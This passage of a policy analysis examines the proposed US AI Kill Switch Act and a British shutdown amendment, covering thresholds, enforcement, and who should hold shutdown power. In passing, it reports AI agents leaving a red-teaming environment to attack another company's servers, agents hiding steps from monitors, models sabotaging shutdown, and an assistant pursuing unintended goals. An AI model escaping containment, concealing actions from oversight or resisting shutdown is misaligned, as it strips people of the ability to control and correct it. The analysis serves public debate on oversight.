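A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the limit for other violations. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is nearly three-quarters of its daily revenue. The EU's daily penalty for disobeying an order about an AI system is capped at 5%. The Secretary could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The Attorney General could also ask a judge to enforce the order. But the bill doesn't let officials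 enter a data centre and switch off the servers, so, as DW points out, it would still rely on the companies' cooperation.

### Testing the draft on hard cases

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models and says the bill addresses the problems behind both, but the bill's text does not clearly cover either.

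The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The July breach began in a test of hacking ability, so Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The government could argue that it would, because red-teaming under the bill takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs before they attacked anyone. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or confine it to a controlled environment, so a developer could argue that the test was still going on while its agents were inside another company's servers. Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

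The main model in the breach was also unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. That reading is open to some doubt, because the requirement to offer the system to others is in the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system. A company that qualified through its public models might therefore have to be able to stop its internal ones as well. On either reading, the bill would not cover a laboratory that had never released anything, however capable its models were.

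Even a released model might fall outside the law at first. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 went on sale in the summer of 2026, so neither had earned anything in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover any model until the January after its release at the earliest, which leaves out the months when unknown faults are most likely to appear. Lieu and Moran presumably meant to count all of a company's large models together. CISA has to update the definitions every year and could clarify this.

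The bill is an even worse fit for the June dispute over Fable 5, which was about misuse by people. The model had not resisted a shutdown, killed anyone or caused $100 million of damage. A government lawyer might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by probing the model for weaknesses, which looks like the testing that the bill excludes. Had the bill been in force, the Commerce Department would probably still have had to use export law.

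**Imminent danger.** Before using the emergency power, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody has been hurt, so the Secretary can already act if an agent hides its preparations for an attack from a monitor. But the requirement leaves a gap for misuse by people. If criminals were about to use an obedient model to attack a power grid, there might be no covered incident until the damage reached $100 million, because the model would be doing what its user wanted. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses similar words only about the measures that companies might have to prepare. Adding "or is about to occur" to the emergency power would close the gap, but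 it would also leave more to the Secretary's judgement.

When the travel agency's assistant bought tickets that nobody wanted, it pursued a goal that neither the developer nor the agency intended. Read literally, the bill counts even this trivial incident as loss of control, because it sets no minimum harm for incidents of this kind. The developer would have to report it, and the Secretary could then give the developer an order about a model that thousands of other businesses use. The order would have to be proportionate, so a worldwide shutdown over plane tickets should fail in court. But the same broad wording would probably overwhelm CISA with reports of agents that hid a failed step from a monitor.

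The federal bill would give a company 15 days to report that its model had sabotaged a shutdown, even if the danger was imminent. CISA could demand documents sooner, but only if it already had some reason to ask. California's law has the same ordinary deadline but requires a report within 24 hours when danger is imminent.

The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a minor fault in a monthly test, but a stop control that fails in an emergency is also a technical defect. On a literal reading, a company could fail to carry out a shutdown order for 29 days, fix the defect, and not have broken the law. Without the exception, its fines might have reached $580 million. The exception should not apply to emergency orders.

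**Open weights.** In an August interview reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can change a downloaded model however they like. The bill's text contains no such exemption. A developer that published a model's weights and earned $500 million a year from hosting it would seem to meet both tests. It would have to be able to "shut down such technology", but it could not shut down other people's copies. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering only copies under the developer's control. CISA could do the same when it updates the definitions, since it must then consider how companies make their weights available.

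The cost threshold has a similar but smaller flaw, because the bill does not specify which date's cloud prices apply. If officials used current prices, a model that cost $150 million in computing to develop would no longer be covered once prices had fallen by a third, even though it would be just as dangerous.

### Will Congress pass it?

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so from a stronger position, because Democrats won control of both chambers and House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest leadership post, on 18 November.

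President Trump is the larger obstacle. Before the elections he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. He might find this bill easier to sign because it has a Republican sponsor and would give the new power to his own administration. But his administration has already stopped a model with an export letter, without having to prove an incident, answer a petition within five days or report to Congress. It may see little need for a law with those conditions.

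Several other bills concern the stopping of AI systems:

- Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) and other reports described the Senate as blocking the bill. In fact one senator did, his fellow Republican Rand Paul, as WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) explains.
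- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced systems. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* notes that it would forbid anyone to deploy such a system without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. This would work like the permits for driverless cars, because a developer that fell out of compliance would have to stop. The programme would also draw up options for extreme cases, up to nationalisation.
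- Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. His bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal regulator was running.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to identify agents, trace who built them and revoke their access. It would help with attribution, but it would not let anyone order a shutdown.

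None of the bills had a date for a vote in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Mark Warner said this was because Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The delay is odd given that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just said the industry must slow down.

A federal law could also restrict what the states do. The original text of the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That would threaten the wider reporting rules California is planning, and developers might argue that it also ruled out the state's proposed power to order an emergency shutdown. According to a later summary from Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, states could keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports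 that no new bill text has followed. Lieu accepts that federal rules may override weaker state ones and says he would oppose a bill that stopped states from going further.

### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored his New Clause 12, which the campaign group ControlAI helped prepare. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* gives the full text.

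The clause would let the government make regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or computer system has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

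This test avoids two of the American bill's problems. The minister would not have to wait for deaths or a fixed amount of damage, although some compromise must already exist. The AI system may also have acted "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so the power would cover a model following criminals' instructions. But the clause applies only to AI available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it might not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a British laboratory.

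To prepare for a shutdown order, data centre operators would have to have the equipment to carry it out, keep a secure channel on which the minister could reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. These duties address steps that failed or were slow in real incidents, such as the delivery of OpenAI's emailed warning in Australia. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another before reopening.

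Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate. If the minister believed an operator was breaking the rules, officials could close the premises and turn off the systems. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

The clause gives an operator the right to go to the High Court and seek compensation only when officials step in against a suspected offence. An operator that obeyed the original order at once would have no such right under the clause, though it could presumably still ask for ordinary judicial review. The clause also makes it an offence to neglect the preparations, but does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the order. The regulations could easily correct both gaps.

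ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. The word appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, so it would not affect when the minister could act.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June alongside many other amendments, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons evidently sent the bill on without it, because the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. By late August, peers were tabling amendments for the bill's Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection can block a change. The power would therefore need a vote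 at a later stage, and the Commons, where the government has a large majority, could still remove it.

The debate took place four days after the US government forced Fable 5 offline. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited this as an example of the risk of depending on foreign suppliers. A power over British data centres would not reduce that risk.

### Who should hold the power?

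Much of this argument starts from the June order. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Lieu similarly complains that there are no set thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic, which lost two models to the order, has called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. The company therefore seems to have objected more to how officials used their power than to their having it.

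The strongest reason to give the power to a senior official is speed. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a scenario in which a developer notices a serious problem in a rival's system, and it could take hours or days to reach the right people there and persuade them to act. A regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency might need to stop several companies at once, which no single company can do. An official can also use intelligence that companies lack, and does not lose revenue by acting.

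Some supporters add that a reliable switch would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to brakes, which allow cars to go fast, and expects developers with good controls to win more customers. That is plausible for customers such as banks and hospitals, though nobody has shown it yet. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of American voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters want an off switch, but it doesn't show who should control one.

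Some critics doubt that a switch is needed. Giella quotes Bill Gates as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. Gates is half right, since OpenAI's agents did take over computers in July, but OpenAI could still stop them once it noticed. But monitoring is not enough if a company sees an alert and carries on, as OpenAI did in June. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reports Paul's objection that Congress might kill innovation by acting before it understands the technology. This is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against requiring companies to be able to turn their products off.

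Other critics accept the need for a switch but distrust whoever would control it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The concern has a precedent, since a federal judge ruled in August that the same administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security had held the bill's power during that dispute, any action that Claude had concealed from a monitor, outside a test, would have counted as a covered incident and given him grounds for an order. He might never have needed to issue one, because a company has a strong reason to agree to whatever an official wants if it knows he can shut down its main product.

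The Secretary could also use the power against users. A covered company must be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service. The Secretary could order suspensions only after an incident, but the order could then include, for example, a newspaper's account.

Mistaken shutdowns are a further danger. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. This claim is too strong for today's systems, since the sudden loss of Fable 5 did limited damage. It becomes more plausible as power companies and hospitals come to rely on AI, particularly if a hacker could send a false order. The bill requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but does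 not require the Secretary to consider that risk when giving an order.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article written with Lisa Klaassen, finds it dangerously unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would shut off and when. Each of the candidates has a serious weakness:

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A minister or cabinet secretary | Can act within hours, and voters can hold the government responsible | Political motives |
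| A security agency such as CISA | Technical staff and access to intelligence | Secrecy, and a habit of treating AI failures as ordinary hacking |
| An independent regulator | Distance from politics, and experience that builds up over time | Slow to set up, and may lack staff |
| A court | Hears both sides and must give reasons | Depends on others to detect the danger and explain it |
| The company | Knows the system best and can act first | Loses money by stopping, and cannot stop a rival's model |

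An independent regulator seems the best safeguard against political retaliation, but formal independence may do little to prevent political interference in the United States. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law meant to protect them. A new agency would also need years to recruit specialists and might start with few, as the EU's AI Office did.

Dividing the decision makes more sense than giving all of it to one person. The company should be free to stop its model at any time, as it would be under both proposals. An official could order an immediate but temporary stop, and someone else would have to approve an extension. American surveillance law already works like this. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise wiretapping a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Under the AI Kill Switch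 Act, by contrast, the Secretary would give the order, judge the company's petition against it, and decide how long it lasted.

### Limiting the power

Critics and supporters have suggested several safeguards against misuse. The two proposals contain some of them.

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | British clause |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Four kinds of incident, two of them with no minimum harm or act of resistance | A compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk |
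| Technical findings | The Secretary acts through CISA but need not publish evidence | Reasons to Parliament within seven days |
| Automatic expiry | None | None |
| Fast review | An answer from the Secretary within five days, then a court with no deadline | High Court, if officials step in against an operator |
| Stepped remedies | Action must be proportionate and may be partial | Shutdown of one AI system or a whole data centre |
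| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it |

Published thresholds make it harder for an official to invent a reason after choosing a target, and they let developers know what to avoid. But no list will include every danger, and a model may come close to a threshold without crossing it. A sensible law would let officials act outside the list for a few days if they explain their reasons to a court.

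A requirement for technical findings would have been useful in June, when the government did not explain its order and Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same thing. An official could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, to state in writing what the model did, how confident the testers are and whether rival models do it too. In an emergency, the statement would have to come after the order. The government could not publish all the evidence, because some might be classified and some might teach attackers a new technique. A judge can read such material in private, and a lawyer with security clearance could argue the company's side, but the bill provides for neither. It requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline.

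If shutdown orders expired automatically, the government would have to keep justifying them. An order might lapse after 14 days, the usual limit for a temporary restraining order, unless a court extended it. If the model is still dangerous after two weeks, the government should by then have enough evidence to persuade a judge. Without that evidence, the public should probably have the model back. The bill has no procedure for lifting an order, so a company that had fixed the fault would depend on the Secretary's goodwill.

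Fast review protects companies and also lets officials act on weaker evidence. Suppose a stop costs $5 million a day, and waiting would risk $1 billion of harm. If a mistaken stop lasts seven days, the longest the bill's petition process can take, it costs $35 million, so officials can justify it once the danger is more than 3.5% likely. If correcting the mistake takes 206 days, the stop costs $1.03 billion, which is more than the harm at risk, so officials could not justify it even if they were certain of the danger. The appeals court in Washington, which would probably also hear appeals under the bill, took 206 days to rule on one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. A deadline for the court would therefore help more than the deadline for the Secretary, who is unlikely to overrule himself within five days.

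Stepped remedies reduce the damage from a mistake. They also make a political shutdown easier to recognise, because the government has to explain why it did not choose a milder one. The bill does reasonably well here, since it requires proportionate action and lets the Secretary order the suspension of particular accounts. However, proportionality under the bill depends only on the nature and immediacy of the incident. A court would have a firmer basis for reviewing an order if the Secretary also had to weigh the harm to people who depend on the model.

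An official could avoid all of these limits by using a different law. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so an administration that could not prove a covered incident, or did not want to answer a petition, could send another letter like the one in June. If Congress wants its procedure to be the normal way to stop an American model, it will also have to say when officials may not use other laws instead.
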